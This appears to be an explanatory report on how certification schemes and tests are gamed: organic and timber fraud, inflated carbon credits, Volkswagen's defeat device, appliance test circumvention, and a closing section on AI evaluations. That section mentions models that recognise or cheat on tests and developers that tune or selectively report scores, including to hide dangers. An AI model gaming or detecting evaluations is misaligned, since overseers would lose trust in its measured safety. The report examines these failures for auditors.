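A rough calculation suggests someone could have noticed. His sales averaged about 1.4 million bushels a year. At 150 bushels an acre, a good yield for organic maize, that would take more than 9,000 acres of certified land, and soybeans, which yield much less, would need far more. An inspector visiting a farm can see how much land it has, but the invoices may be in a broker's office in another state. American rules at the time let many brokers and traders work without a certificate, so often no inspector looked at both the land and the invoices.

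This check would not have caught everyone. Mark Haines, an Iowa farmer, sold more than $6.5 million of grain as organic although he had used treated seed, which the rules forbid, and hid this from the state agency that certified him. A judge sentenced him to 33 months, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. When a farmer breaks the rules on certified land, the tonnes sold can still match the acres certified. To catch this, an inspector would need to find the seed invoices or chemical residues, or arrive during spraying.

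### Used cooking oil and timber

The evidence is weaker for used cooking oil, which refineries turn into biodiesel. EU countries can count fuel from this oil twice towards their renewable transport targets, because the oil is waste and needs no new farmland. The rule helped make used oil more expensive at times than fresh palm oil. A trader can then profit by labelling fresh oil as used, and the fuel may cause the deforestation that the rule was meant to avoid.

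Used cooking oil comes from thousands of restaurants and food stalls, which usually sign a declaration for the collector. Auditors visit only some of them. Transport & Environment, a European campaign group, has compared exports with estimates of how much oil each country could collect, and argues that Malaysia exports more than is plausible. This is the mill calculation applied to a whole country. The result is grounds for suspicion but not proof of fraud, because nobody knows exactly how much oil Malaysian kitchens throw away and the country also imports some. Even if the national total is impossible, the comparison doesn't identify the traders responsible.

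Some false timber declarations have been proved in court. In 2015 the American flooring retailer Lumber Liquidators pleaded guilty to charges over imported wood, including oak from the Russian Far East declared on import papers as a European species. The case concerned customs law and illegal logging, not a false sustainability label.

The Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) has compared buyers' and sellers' records and found false claims about its label, including in the trades in charcoal and paulownia, a light wood used for furniture. It has suspended or barred companies as a result. These findings are stronger evidence than a campaign group's estimate, but they are not criminal convictions, and a company may have made a bookkeeping error.

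The evidence on birch is less certain. FSC stopped certifying Russian and Belarusian wood after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. World Forest ID, a non-profit that collects reference samples of wood, later tested labelled birch products on sale in Britain and reported that many did not match their stated origin. The tests suggest that banned wood is being sold under false papers, but they can't show who changed them.

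### Which checks would catch a false tonne?

#### Comparing both sides of a sale

In transaction verification, a scheme compares sellers' records with buyers' records. If a mill keeps a second set of books that shows its auditor certified sales of 200 tonnes, but its customers recorded purchases of 260, the comparison reveals the discrepancy. This is a considerable improvement on auditing each company separately, since different certifiers may audit the mill and its customers and never compare their records.

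FSC does this for selected products and regions, usually after a warning sign. It once planned to require companies to record their certified sales on an online platform, but made the platform voluntary after companies resisted, partly because they did not want to reveal their suppliers and customers. Selective checks cost less, but fraud in a trade that has not been selected can continue for years. Even a complete comparison fails if the buyer takes part in the fraud, or if the false claim was made before the first recorded sale.

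#### Import certificates

In 2017 the Washington Post reported that a shipload of about 36 million pounds of soybeans had left Ukraine as ordinary cargo, passed through Turkey and arrived in California as organic. The US Department of Agriculture's Strengthening Organic Enforcement rule, in force since March 2024, now requires an electronic certificate for every organic shipment entering the country. The exporter's certifier issues the certificate and states the quantity on it, so officials can compare a cargo with its paperwork and total what each exporter has sent.

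The certificates would not have stopped Constant, whose grain was American, but other parts of the rule are more relevant to his case. Most brokers and traders now need certification. Inspectors must reconcile volumes and trace some products back towards their source, and certifiers must inspect at least 5 per cent of their clients each year without notice. A certifier could still approve an import without checking it properly, so the checks on imports depend heavily on how often American officials audit the foreign certifiers.

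#### The EU's biofuel database

The EU opened its Union Database for Biofuels in 2024. Companies have to enter each transaction from production until the fuel reaches the market. A central record makes it harder to sell the same tonne twice or to sell more fuel than the raw material could yield, even when buyer and seller are in different countries and use different schemes.

The database is much less effective against a false first entry. If a collector records 100 tonnes of fresh palm oil as used cooking oil, everyone after that will trade 100 tonnes and the database will balance. Inspectors would still have to visit a random sample of restaurants and check whether they could have supplied the oil.

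#### Laboratory tests

Trees take up chemical elements from local soil and water, so a laboratory can check where wood grew by comparing the proportions of these elements with those in samples from known forests. A seller cannot change the result by forging an invoice. The test needs good reference samples, though, and may not distinguish wood from opposite sides of a border that runs through one forest.

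Other products are harder to verify by testing. A residue test can show that a farmer sprayed a crop, but a clean result does not prove that the crop was organic, since some chemicals disappear before harvest. Radiocarbon dating can distinguish plant-based diesel from fossil diesel, but not used palm oil from fresh. No laboratory can confirm a mass-balance claim, because the scheme allows certified and ordinary goods to be mixed.

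These tests are probably most useful for choosing which paperwork to investigate. A scheme would learn more by testing a few hundred random products and then reconciling the volumes of every supplier whose product fails than by using either method alone.

### When the rules create the false benefit

A carbon credit represents one tonne of carbon dioxide that a project has removed from the air or kept out of it. A company can buy credits to offset its own emissions. For a project that protects a forest, someone first has to estimate how much forest would have disappeared without the project, which nobody can observe. This estimate is called the baseline.

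Suppose a developer predicts that loggers and farmers will clear 1,000 hectares of a forest over ten years. With the project in place, they clear 100, and the developer claims to have saved 900. But similar land nearby, without a project, lost forest at a rate equivalent to 150 hectares here. The project therefore saved about 50 hectares and received credit for 18 times as many.

An auditor can confirm from satellite images that 100 hectares disappeared, and can check that the developer followed the approved forecasting method. Every statement in the file may be accurate. This is what Cihon and colleagues call means-ends decoupling, because the developer meets the criteria without producing the intended benefit.

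The developer also has an incentive to inflate the forecast. Raising it by a tenth would earn credit for another 100 hectares, as much as the developer could earn by preventing all the remaining clearance, which would take years of work with local people.

#### Forests

*Action needed to make carbon offsets from tropical forest conservation work* (West, Wunder and colleagues, 2023) tested such baselines in Peru, Colombia, the Democratic Republic of Congo, Tanzania, Zambia and Cambodia. It used a method called synthetic control, which combined several unprotected areas into a comparison forest for each project, with earlier losses that closely matched the project's. If the two forests lost trees at the same rate before the project and at different rates afterwards, the project probably caused the difference.

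The researchers began with 27 projects on 31 sites and dropped five sites where the comparison was poor. Only six of the remaining 26 showed some evidence of reduced deforestation, and the reduction was generally smaller than the developer had claimed. The results were best in Peru, where projects cut losses by an average of 686 hectares a year in one analysis. But the developers there had forecast average losses of 3,661 hectares a year.

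Eighteen projects had published enough information for West and colleagues to recalculate their credits. The developers forecast that these projects could generate up to 89 million credits by 2020. The comparison forests supported only 5.5 million, or 6 per cent. Companies and individuals had already used 14.6 million credits from the same projects to offset emissions. These figures come from the January 2023 preprint.

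Verra, which certified the projects, objected that synthetic controls miss local causes of deforestation, such as a new road near one forest but not another. Later that year, Edward Mitchard and other scientists published a rebuttal criticising the satellite data, the choice of comparison areas and some of the calculations. Mitchard's company sells forest mapping, including to people in the carbon market, but that doesn't make the criticism wrong.

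The objection about local causes is a good reason to doubt the figure for any single project. It explains the whole pattern less convincingly, because missed causes should make some projects look better than they are and others look worse. To explain such a large gap, local causes would have to be systematically worse at project sites. West and colleagues also got similar results when they chose the comparison areas differently.

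They do not conclude that all the projects failed. A small sample can miss a real effect, and another study found that annual deforestation was about 0.2 per cent at project sites, compared with 0.4 per cent on similar land. Halving deforestation would be a real achievement, but still much less than the developers claimed.

The study also doesn't show that developers cheated. West and colleagues suggest three possible causes: honest but poor forecasts, baselines that stayed fixed for ten years while conditions changed, and deliberate inflation to sell more credits. The first two can happen as they did in Brazil, where government policy sharply reduced deforestation after 2004. Projects there used the high earlier rates as their baseline, so they could take credit for reductions the policy had caused.

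#### Cookstoves

Other projects hand out stoves that burn less wood. The number of credits they receive depends on how many families use the new stove, how often, and how much wood they would have burned otherwise. Gill-Wiehl, Kammen and Haya (2024), in *Pervasive over-crediting from cookstove offset methodologies*, recalculated the credits of 51 projects in 25 countries, which accounted for 40 per cent of all credits under the five methods they examined. They estimated that the projects had received 9.2 times as many credits as they should have.

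Some of this inflation came from surveys. Under one common method, a surveyor asks a family whether it used its new stove in the last week or month. If the family says yes, credits are issued as if it had used the stove for every meal for one to two years, with a discount if it also reports using the old one. The surveyor works for the developer, and people tend to give the answer they think a visitor wants.

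| Measure | Developers' surveys | Independent studies |
|---|---|---|
| Families that used the new stove at all | 86% | 58% |
| Meals they cooked on it | 98% | 52% |
| Meals for which they also used the old stove | 2% | 68% |

Multiplying the first two rows gives 84 per cent of possible use according to the developers and 30 per cent according to the independent studies. That difference alone would inflate the credits nearly threefold.

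The largest error was in the estimated share of firewood that people cut faster than it grows back. Burning wood that regrows adds little carbon dioxide to the air in the long run, so saving it earns fewer credits. The methods let developers use a default value for this share or calculate their own, and Gill-Wiehl and colleagues found that the values developers used were too high.

Developers can fairly object that studies of other families are a poor guide to their own customers. Gill-Wiehl and colleagues chose studies of very similar projects, but the independent figures for stove use still ranged from 16 to 85 per cent of meals. To allow for this variation, they ran a simulation that drew many values from such ranges. The figure of 9.2 is therefore an estimate for the whole sample, and an individual project could be much better or worse.

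A newer method from Gold Standard, another crediting scheme, had the best result. It tracks every household through meters or fuel sales, and its projects received only 1.5 times as many credits as they should have. However, the sample for this method covered only stoves that burn wood pellets, and Gill-Wiehl and colleagues accepted the metered data without correction. A meter also can't measure what a family would have cooked with without the project.

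#### Across project types

*Systematic assessment of the achieved emission reductions of carbon crediting projects* (Probst, Toetzke and colleagues, 2024) combined studies that compared forest, stove, wind farm, industrial gas and other projects with a credible estimate of what would have happened without them. It found that most of the credits did not represent real reductions, though quality varied greatly by project type. Projects that destroyed a potent industrial gas did relatively well, perhaps because a factory can measure the gas and often has little other reason to destroy it, whereas investors might have built many of the wind farms anyway.

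The review extends the finding beyond forests and stoves, but it is not fully independent of the two earlier studies because West, Gill-Wiehl and Haya are also among its authors. The schemes' operators can also reply that they have since replaced their methods, so a review of past credits is weak evidence about new ones. That is a reasonable defence, but companies have already used many of the old credits.

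### The C-Quest case

C-Quest Capital, a large developer of cookstove projects, is accused of breaking even the generous rules. In October 2024, prosecutors in New York charged its former chief executive, Kenneth Newcombe, and its head of carbon accounting, Tridip Goswami, with fraud, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges In Multi-Year Fraud Scheme*. Jason Steele, its former chief operating officer, pleaded guilty to three conspiracy charges and is cooperating.

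The indictment alleges that surveys in Malawi and Zambia in August 2021 showed about half the savings the company had expected. Newcombe wrote that this was "a disaster for us". Goswami later told the others that the only option left was to "revise" the results, and someone outside the company filled in new survey forms to match. Prosecutors also allege that staff repaired or rebuilt broken and missing stoves in the homes chosen for a survey, then reported them as working.

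Both men deny wrongdoing. Goswami said he was "a mere employee" and did not think anyone had manipulated data, according to Down To Earth's *Discredited again*. reddmonitor's *C-Quest files for bankruptcy* reports that a spokesperson for Newcombe called the accusations part of an investment firm's scheme to take over the company.

A judge delayed the trial in December 2024 while Newcombe had cancer treatment, according to Carbon Pulse's *Poor health of former CQC executive Newcombe delays US fraud trial* (2024). The following August, the judge declined a government request to speed up the case, according to Quantum Commodity Intelligence's *Judge declines US govt. request to speed up C-Quest case* (2025). Quantum Commodity Intelligence also reported that the next conference was then due in 2026 because of Newcombe's health. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which polices American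 commodity markets, has also sued Newcombe. Its *Complaint for Injunctive and Other Equitable Relief* (2024) dates the alleged conduct from at least 2019.

Prosecutors did not charge the company, because it reported the misconduct itself, cooperated, and agreed to cancel as many credits as it had wrongly obtained. The company filed for bankruptcy in February 2025. Verra, which had issued the credits, suspended 27 of its projects and acknowledged that Newcombe had sat on Verra's board until the end of 2023. Verra later cancelled five million credits, according to Keating's *Verra cancels five million 'overissued' cookstove credits listed by C-Quest Capital*.

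Cancelling those credits only returns the projects to what the rules allow. Suppose an honest survey would have earned a developer 500 credits, but it invented data to get 1,000. Cancelling the extra 500 removes the fraud, but if the method itself gives 9.2 times too many credits, the remaining 500 represent only about 54 tonnes. A court can punish the developer for the false survey, but it has no reason to question the method.

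American regulators may now put more pressure on the schemes. The CFTC made carbon credit fraud an enforcement priority in September 2026 and has at least one investigation under way, according to Jones Day's *CFTC Scrutiny Of Carbon Markets Has Implications For Carbon Credit Registries* (2026). The law firm warns that schemes that recklessly publish a developer's false data could be liable, as could the auditors who verify it. But it says a possible defence is that no recognised standard exists for calculating these credits. The CFTC withdrew its guidance on carbon credits in 2025.

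### Taking the baseline away from the seller

The most direct reform is to have someone other than the developer set the baseline. West and colleagues describe two ways to do it.

A government agency can set one baseline for a whole region and divide it among the projects there. Developers then can't base the forecast on a convenient period or a threatened patch of forest, and they don't get credit for a national policy that reduces deforestation everywhere. But a mistake in the regional forecast affects every project, and a government that sells credits itself may also want a high baseline.

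The alternative is a dynamic baseline, which is updated as comparison land changes. In the example above, the developer would have received credit for 50 hectares because the comparison forest lost the equivalent of 150. However, good comparison land may not exist, someone could deliberately damage the comparison land to make the project look better, and developers cannot tell investors in advance how many credits to expect. Where good comparison land exists, a dynamic baseline is probably still the better protection, because a wrong forecast doesn't stay in place for a decade.

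Verra moved towards regional baselines with a new forest method in 2023. Under this method, Verra provides the deforestation data and allocates expected losses according to the risk in each area, instead of leaving the forecast to the project developer. This removes the worst of the conflict of interest, but some remains because Verra charges a fee for each credit it issues.

A buyer's or seller's government can also refuse to accept the numbers. Kenya would not authorise KOKO Networks, which sold ethanol stoves and fuel, to sell credits internationally, and the company collapsed, according to Down To Earth's *Kenya's latest carbon credit crackdown reveals questionable practices, players' sneaky ways*. Some commentators say KOKO had inflated its credits, but the dispute was mainly over volume, because the government thought the company would take up too much of the country's quota. Late enforcement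 can also harm the people a scheme serves, since KOKO had used the expected income to subsidise cleaner fuel for more than a million poor households.

The Integrity Council for the Voluntary Carbon Market tries to intervene earlier. Its Core Carbon Principles, published in 2023, require credits to come from reductions that would not have happened otherwise and that developers have estimated conservatively. The Council assesses each scheme, then each type of credit, and lets credits that pass both assessments carry its label. In 2024 it refused the label to credits issued under eight existing methods for renewable power because the methods did not test strictly enough whether projects needed the income from credits. It later approved Verra's new forest method.

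These decisions show that the Council is willing to reject a large part of the market. But the label is voluntary, so a scheme can keep selling credits that failed. The Council also assesses methods rather than each project's data, so a developer could still submit false surveys to a scheme with an excellent method. Buyers also need independent measurements of a random sample of labelled projects, with all results published, including embarrassing ones.

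## Products designed to perform well only in the test

Independent measurement can still mislead if a manufacturer designs its product for the test. Laboratories need fixed instructions so that they get the same result for the same refrigerator, and manufacturers need to see those instructions to know what to build. But a manufacturer that knows the test's temperature, load and length can concentrate its engineering on those conditions. Improving a product only at the tested setting earns the same label as improving it at every setting, and usually costs less.

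Manufacturers do this to three degrees:

- **Legal optimisation.** Engineers tune a car for the speeds in the official test. Drivers benefit at those speeds, and perhaps less at others.
- **Exploiting a gap in the method.** If the test keeps a refrigerator's door shut for days, the manufacturer adds a feature that saves energy only when nobody opens the door.
- **Detecting the test.** Software recognises the test conditions and changes how the product runs, much as some AI models can recognise an evaluation.

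An outsider who sees a good score in the laboratory and a poor one elsewhere often can't tell which of these has happened.

### Volkswagen's diesels

American regulators approve new cars based on laboratory tests. The car stands on rollers while a driver follows a fixed pattern of speeds, and instruments measure the exhaust. The limit for nitrogen oxides (NOx), which harm the lungs and help form smog, was about 0.043 grams per kilometre for the Volkswagen diesels at issue.

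Software in Volkswagen's cars monitored the position of the steering wheel, the speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure, according to the violation notice quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*. Steering position helps identify a test because the car is on rollers, where the wheels turn but nobody steers. When the readings matched the official test, the software switched the emissions controls fully on. In normal driving it turned them down, and nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions rose to as much as 40 times the limit, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. Volkswagen had a commercial reason to turn the controls down, because running them fully uses more fuel, or more of a urea solution that the driver has to refill. Nearly half a million cars in the United States had the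 software, according to Yacobucci (2015), writing for the Congressional Research Service.

The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, exposed the gap by accident. According to Thiruvengadam (2019), one of the researchers the ICCT hired at West Virginia University, road tests in Europe had found high NOx emissions from diesels, and the ICCT wanted to show European legislators that the versions sold in America could be clean. The contract was worth only about $69,000, according to a presentation by Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016).

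Thompson, Carder and colleagues put portable measuring equipment in three cars and drove them on five routes in California, including motorways, city streets and mountain roads (*In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, 2014). California's regulator also tested two of the cars on rollers. *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (WVU Today, 2015) later identified these two as Volkswagens.

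| Car | NOx in the laboratory | NOx on the road |
|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen with a NOx trap | 0.022 g/km, about half the limit | 15 to 35 times the limit |
| Volkswagen with urea treatment | 0.016 g/km, over a third of the limit | 5 to 20 times the limit |
| Another maker's car with urea treatment | Not tested | At or below the limit, except about 10 times on mountain roads |

The road and the equipment are unlikely to explain the gap, since the third car mostly met the limit on the same routes. Cold engines didn't explain it either. A cold start usually produces more NOx, but the road tests began with warm engines. Even so, Thompson and colleagues confined their conclusions to the three cars.

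These measurements could not show what caused the gap. The researchers reported in May 2014, and Volkswagen announced a voluntary recall that December. The company blamed technical faults and unusual driving conditions, but California retested recalled cars and found that they still emitted too much NOx. Volkswagen's engineers admitted to the software on 3 September 2015, after regulators made clear they would not approve its 2016 diesels without an explanation.

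The official test had missed the software for years because it recreated the conditions that switched the controls on. Testing more cars the same way, or at more independent laboratories, would only have produced more passing results.

The problem extended well beyond one company. Research described by NASA Earth Observatory (2017) found that light-duty diesels emitted 2.3 times the NOx limit on average. The EU produced nearly 70 per cent of the excess from light-duty vehicles, according to the Stockholm Environment Institute. These figures don't show how much of the excess came from software that detects tests, and how much from ordinary tuning or gaps in the rules.

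### Appliances and the ANTICSS project

After the diesel scandal, the EU paid 19 organisations in eight countries to find out whether tests of household appliances were also prone to gaming. The project, ANTICSS, ran from 2018 to 2021. It provides the closest precedent for the gaming of a test in an EU harmonised standard. Meeting such a standard gives a manufacturer a presumption of conformity with the law.

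Oeko-Institut's *Closing all roads to circumvention of EU ecodesign and energy labelling legislation* (2021), the final report of the ANTICSS project, defines circumvention as designing a product, or prescribing test instructions, so that the product behaves differently in the test and gets a better result. This can happen in three ways. The product can detect the test automatically, someone can alter it or set it up specially beforehand, or its performance can change soon after the customer starts using it. The report calls behaviour that exploits a weakness in the rules but also occurs, at least occasionally, in real use a "jeopardy effect". It classes a product model that does this to a significant extent as "borderline to circumvention".

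The ANTICSS team asked 278 experts for suspicious cases, received 39 and kept 18. Laboratories in Germany, Italy, Spain and the Netherlands tested 24 models from eight product categories. They tested each model with the standard method, then again with only the suspect condition changed, such as the room temperature, the load or a special instruction. The team treated a difference as significant if it exceeded the tolerance that regulators allow when they check a manufacturer's figures.

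Six models failed this comparison.

| Product | What the laboratory changed or checked | Standard test | Modified test | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dishwasher | Left all racks and baskets in place | 16 place settings, 47.2 Wh each | 12 place settings, 60.9 Wh each | Circumvention |
| Washing machine | Used other loads | 0.55 kWh at 5 kg, 0.81 kWh at 10 kg | 0.95 kWh at 6 kg | Borderline |
| Ovens (two models, figures for one) | Left the shelf guides in | 71 litres | 62 litres | Borderline |
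| Oven (a third model) | Recorded the temperature during the energy test | About 190°C expected | Fell to 89°C after about 20 minutes | Borderline |
| Refrigerator | Counted the power used by its display | 169 kWh a year | 186 kWh a year | Borderline |

The dishwasher's manufacturer told laboratories, but not customers, to remove a rack and split the cutlery basket. The standard required laboratories to follow the manufacturer's instructions. A customer who left everything in place would fit in a quarter fewer dishes and use 34 per cent more water per place setting.

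One oven's manual contained a yoghurt recipe that called for an empty oven. The standard required laboratories to remove any part the manual described as inessential before measuring the oven's volume, so the recipe added nine litres to the result.

The refrigerator's display switched off after 24 hours without a door opening, and nobody opens the door during the standard test. ANTICSS assumed that a household is away for 20 days a year. Over the other 345 days, a 2.1-watt display uses about 17 kWh, enough to move this model from class A+++ to A++. No other result in the table changed a model's energy class.

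The washing machine is the most suspicious of the borderline cases. It used 73 per cent more energy to wash 6 kilograms than 5, but less for 10 kilograms than for 6. The two efficient loads, 5 and 10 kilograms, were the half and full loads specified in the standard. The machine may have had a sensor that recognised these loads, which would make this circumvention, but ANTICSS did not prove that, or that any other model automatically detected the test.

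The team deliberately chose suspicious models, so six out of 24 isn't an estimate of how common the problem is. The team's estimates of the energy savings lost each year are also very uncertain, ranging from 395 to 5,982 terajoules. About two-thirds of the higher figure comes from televisions that dim during fast-moving pictures like those in the test video. One of the three televisions tested did this, but its manufacturer had declared a higher power consumption than the laboratory measured, so ANTICSS did not class it as circumvention.

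### Which countermeasures have worked?

Road tests have probably done the most to reduce diesel emissions in Europe. Before they became compulsory, ICCT (2014) analysed 97 trips by 15 modern diesel cars and found that their NOx emissions averaged about seven times the limit set by the EU's Euro 6 standard. From September 2017, new types of car had to pass a test on public roads as well as in the laboratory. Roadside sensors in cities such as Paris and London later recorded much lower NOx from diesels approved under the new rules than from the first Euro 6 models. The limit had not changed, so the road test is the most likely explanation, although the EU also introduced a new laboratory test in 2017 and the diesel emissions scandal had put manufacturers under pressure.

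Regulators have also caught offenders by varying the test conditions. A week after it accused Volkswagen, EPA told manufacturers that it was adding tests to find such software, but not what the tests were, according to The Auto Channel's *EPA Update on Recent Volkswagen Announcement* (2015). In January 2017 the agency accused Fiat Chrysler of using undisclosed software in about 104,000 Jeep and Ram diesels, which the additional testing had flagged. *On-Road and Chassis Dynamometer Testing of Light-duty Diesel Passenger Cars*, by the West Virginia researchers Besch, Chalagalla and Carder, reports that 2015 Jeeps emitted four to eight times the NOx limit on town and country roads, and that Rams reached about 25 times the limit on motorways. Fiat Chrysler's American subsidiary pleaded guilty to conspiracy in 2022.

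For appliances, one member of ANTICSS built a tool that chooses random test conditions for refrigerators. The oven results led to a change in how the standard measures volume. There is no comparable evidence of how either affected products in the shops.

Buying products from shops prevents a manufacturer from sending the laboratory a specially prepared one. It can also reveal more ordinary failures. In EEPLIANT2, authorities from 15 EU countries checked documents and tested products, and found problems with 40 per cent of household refrigerators and 79 per cent of professional ones. But if every unit has the same test-detecting software, one bought from a shop will pass the standard test too, so the buyer has to test it under different conditions.

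Legal bans are weak without such tests. Software like Volkswagen's, which the law calls a defeat device, was already illegal in the US when the company installed it. Since 2019, new EU ecodesign regulations have banned appliances that detect a test and automatically change their performance. That wording doesn't cover the dishwasher, because a laboratory technician removed the rack by hand. ANTICSS recommended a wider ban, and the EU's 2024 regulation on ecodesign for sustainable products largely adopted it. The regulation also prohibits special test instructions that improve a result and products whose performance changes soon after first use, but only for products with detailed rules under that regulation.

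### The price of a less predictable test

Road tests can be much less repeatable than laboratory tests, as the Volkswagen with urea treatment shows. In three laboratory runs, its NOx emissions averaged 0.016 grams per kilometre, with a standard deviation of 0.002. On a drive of nearly 4,000 kilometres between California and Washington State, they averaged 0.26, with a standard deviation of 0.21, and the car met the limit on flat stretches at a steady 120 kilometres an hour. Measurements this variable are easily good enough to identify a car that emits 15 times the limit, but one trip would be poor evidence that a car is 20 per cent over it.

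Regulators usually deal with this by allowing a margin, which manufacturers can then use. When the EU introduced its road test, it allowed diesel cars to emit 2.1 times the laboratory limit on the road, or 168 milligrams of NOx per kilometre instead of 80. It later reduced the multiple to 1.43, which still allowed 114 milligrams.

Manufacturers and regulators also disagree about what counts as normal use. Some carmakers programmed their emissions controls to work fully only in mild weather and argued that this protected the engine. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that Volkswagen software that kept the controls fully on only between 15 and 33°C was a defeat device. It said the exception for protecting the engine could not cover software that reduced the controls for most of the year. The television's manufacturer said its dimming function would work during sports programmes, but the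 laboratory's experts thought real broadcasts never moved as fast as the test video.

A modified test may not be enough to penalise a manufacturer. ANTICSS did not establish that its methods give repeatable results. Some experts think authorities can use a test outside the harmonised standard only to question a manufacturer. Others argue that circumvention is an act of design, not a product characteristic that needs a standard test method, so a court could consider any convincing evidence. A reasonable compromise is to keep the fixed test for the figure on the label and use varied tests to find products that need investigation. An unexpected result would then lead to an inspection of the software or the instructions, as it eventually did with Volkswagen.

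### Euro 7

The EU's latest vehicle standard, Euro 7, combines several of these methods. It has applied to new types of car and van since 29 November 2026, under *Regulation (EU) 2024/1257* (2024), and will cover nearly all new cars and vans from 29 November 2027, according to Libnanews' *Euro 7*. Realitatea Financiară's *Norma Euro 7 intră în vigoare* reports that the standard keeps Euro 6's limits for exhaust gases but tightens those for solid particles. Road tests continue, and cars have to stay within the limits for up to 160,000 kilometres or eight years, according to To Vima's *EU Euro 7 Emissions Rules Set New Limits for Vehicles*. A manufacturer therefore gains less from a car that is clean only when new.

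Euro 7 also requires on-board systems that monitor emissions while people drive, and gives drivers access to the data, according to a European Parliament summary. Software that recognises an official test would be much less useful to a manufacturer if the car recorded its emissions on every trip. But the manufacturer supplies the monitoring system as well as the engine, so authorities will still need to check its readings against those from their own equipment on ordinary roads.

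## How AI safety evaluations are gamed

An AI developer can tune a model to a test, much as Volkswagen tuned its diesels to pass emissions tests. A model may also recognise a test or cheat on it without anyone at the company planning this, in which case the score can mislead the developer as well as the public. Auditors should check the company's choices, such as which results it published, for signs of gaming by the developer, and check what the model did during the test for signs of gaming by the model.

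Most of the evidence that developers game evaluations comes from capability tests, where they want a high score. On a test of whether Heron can help with biological weapons, its developer would want a low score. The same methods can often raise or lower a score, but evidence that companies have made models look more capable doesn't show that any company has hidden a danger.

### Contamination and training towards a test

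Contamination can happen without any intention to cheat, because developers train models largely on text from the web, which may include the test.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a search for contamination in a popular set of 500 programming tasks. In each task, a model must repair a fault in real public software, and hidden tests check the repair. OpenAI had one of its models question three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about each task. For at least some tasks, all three could reproduce the original human repair or exact details of the task.

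GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a setting that the instructions never mentioned. GPT-5.2's written reasoning drew on the software's release notes, which described that setting. OpenAI has stopped reporting scores on this benchmark. OpenAI's evidence shows that the models had seen some of the tasks, but not how many points this added to their scores.

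A developer can also deliberately train a model on a known test. In a correction to its *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic disclosed that it had trained the model on the public test puzzles of the ARC-AGI-1 benchmark, as well as on the practice puzzles. The published scores came from a separate set of puzzles that Anthropic had not used in training, so they did not simply measure memory. But training on very similar puzzles may still raise a model's score more than its ability at other tasks.

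Training a model on test material can make it look more dangerous or safer than it is, depending on the type of test. It will look more dangerous if it was accidentally trained on the answers to a virology test, and safer if its developer trained it to refuse a published list of attacks.

### Choosing the settings

ARC-AGI-3, a later benchmark in the same series, consists of puzzle games whose rules a model has to work out. In September 2026 ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses (software that connects a model to a test). Astra scored 62.7 per cent with one and 99.9 per cent with the other, according to the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

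The standard harness is the same for every company's models and keeps only the notes that the model writes down between one move and the next. The other harness uses OpenAI's own features, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning and summarise long conversations. The choice of harness affected Astra's score more than the amount of reasoning it was allowed. Even with reasoning switched off, Astra scored 96.7 per cent with OpenAI's features, far above its best score without them.

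ARC Prize ran both tests, labelled both scores and explained the difference, so these results don't prove gaming. OpenAI had argued for such settings in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), which reported that the settings raised the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent on the public games. The company benefits from a higher score, but it also uses these settings in its products, so scores obtained with them may be a better guide to what customers get.

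Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent, which can mislead readers because the scores came from different harnesses. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that its own coverage did this. On the standard harness, which produced Sol's score, Astra scored 62.7 per cent, which is still a very large rise.

On Heron's biological-weapons test, the developer would have the opposite incentive. It could ask for the plain harness, arguing that using the same harness treats all companies equally. Heron would then look much less capable than it would be for an attacker who used the developer's own tools.

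Deciding what a test covers involves similar choices. When evaluators tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, safety filters intercepted some prompts. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, an older model then answered in Anthropic's own apps, while customers who connected their own software got a refusal. An evaluator could count the refusal as a failure or accept the older model's answer. Both methods are defensible, but they measure different things, and a developer could publish whichever result looked better without mentioning the other.

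### Reporting the best of many attempts

Suppose a developer makes 27 variants of a model that are all equally good. Each has a true score of 70 on some test, and the standard error of each measured score is 3 points. Most of the measured scores will fall between 64 and 76. If the developer publishes only the highest, the expected result is

70 + 2.0 × 3 = 76,

because the largest of 27 independent draws from a normal distribution is, on average, about 2.0 standard errors above the mean. The developer has gained 6 points without improving anything. Most of the gain comes early: the best of ten attempts would be about 4.6 points too high, and the best of 50 about 6.7.

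*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reports that Meta tested 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, shortly before it released its Llama 4 models. On Chatbot Arena, a user types a request, sees answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one, and a statistical model turns the votes into scores. The researchers combined records of about 2 million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. They found that some companies could test many variants privately and publish only the one they preferred. Google had ten private variants in early 2025, while academic laboratories had none.

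The researchers secretly entered two identical copies of one model to see how much luck affected the scores. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. They also entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097.

LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, pointing out that the identical copies had overlapping confidence intervals. That is correct, and the 17-point gap is only about 1.1 standard errors, which is within ordinary chance variation. But a developer that picks the best of many scores benefits from this variation, so the objection doesn't answer the criticism.

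LMArena had a stronger objection about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues had simulated it, and their paper reports a gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. LMArena replied that the simulation used an arbitrary amount of variation. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 private tests with 3,000 votes, which would shrink towards zero as new users voted on the released model. It also said that any provider could test variants privately, and promised to mark some scores as provisional until enough new votes had come in.

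New votes correct for luck, but if the variants really differ, a company can still choose the one that Arena's voters like best. LMArena considers this a benefit because it helps companies find their best models. The programmer and blogger Willison objected that a company has a strong incentive to game the ranking if it can quietly drop its other entries.

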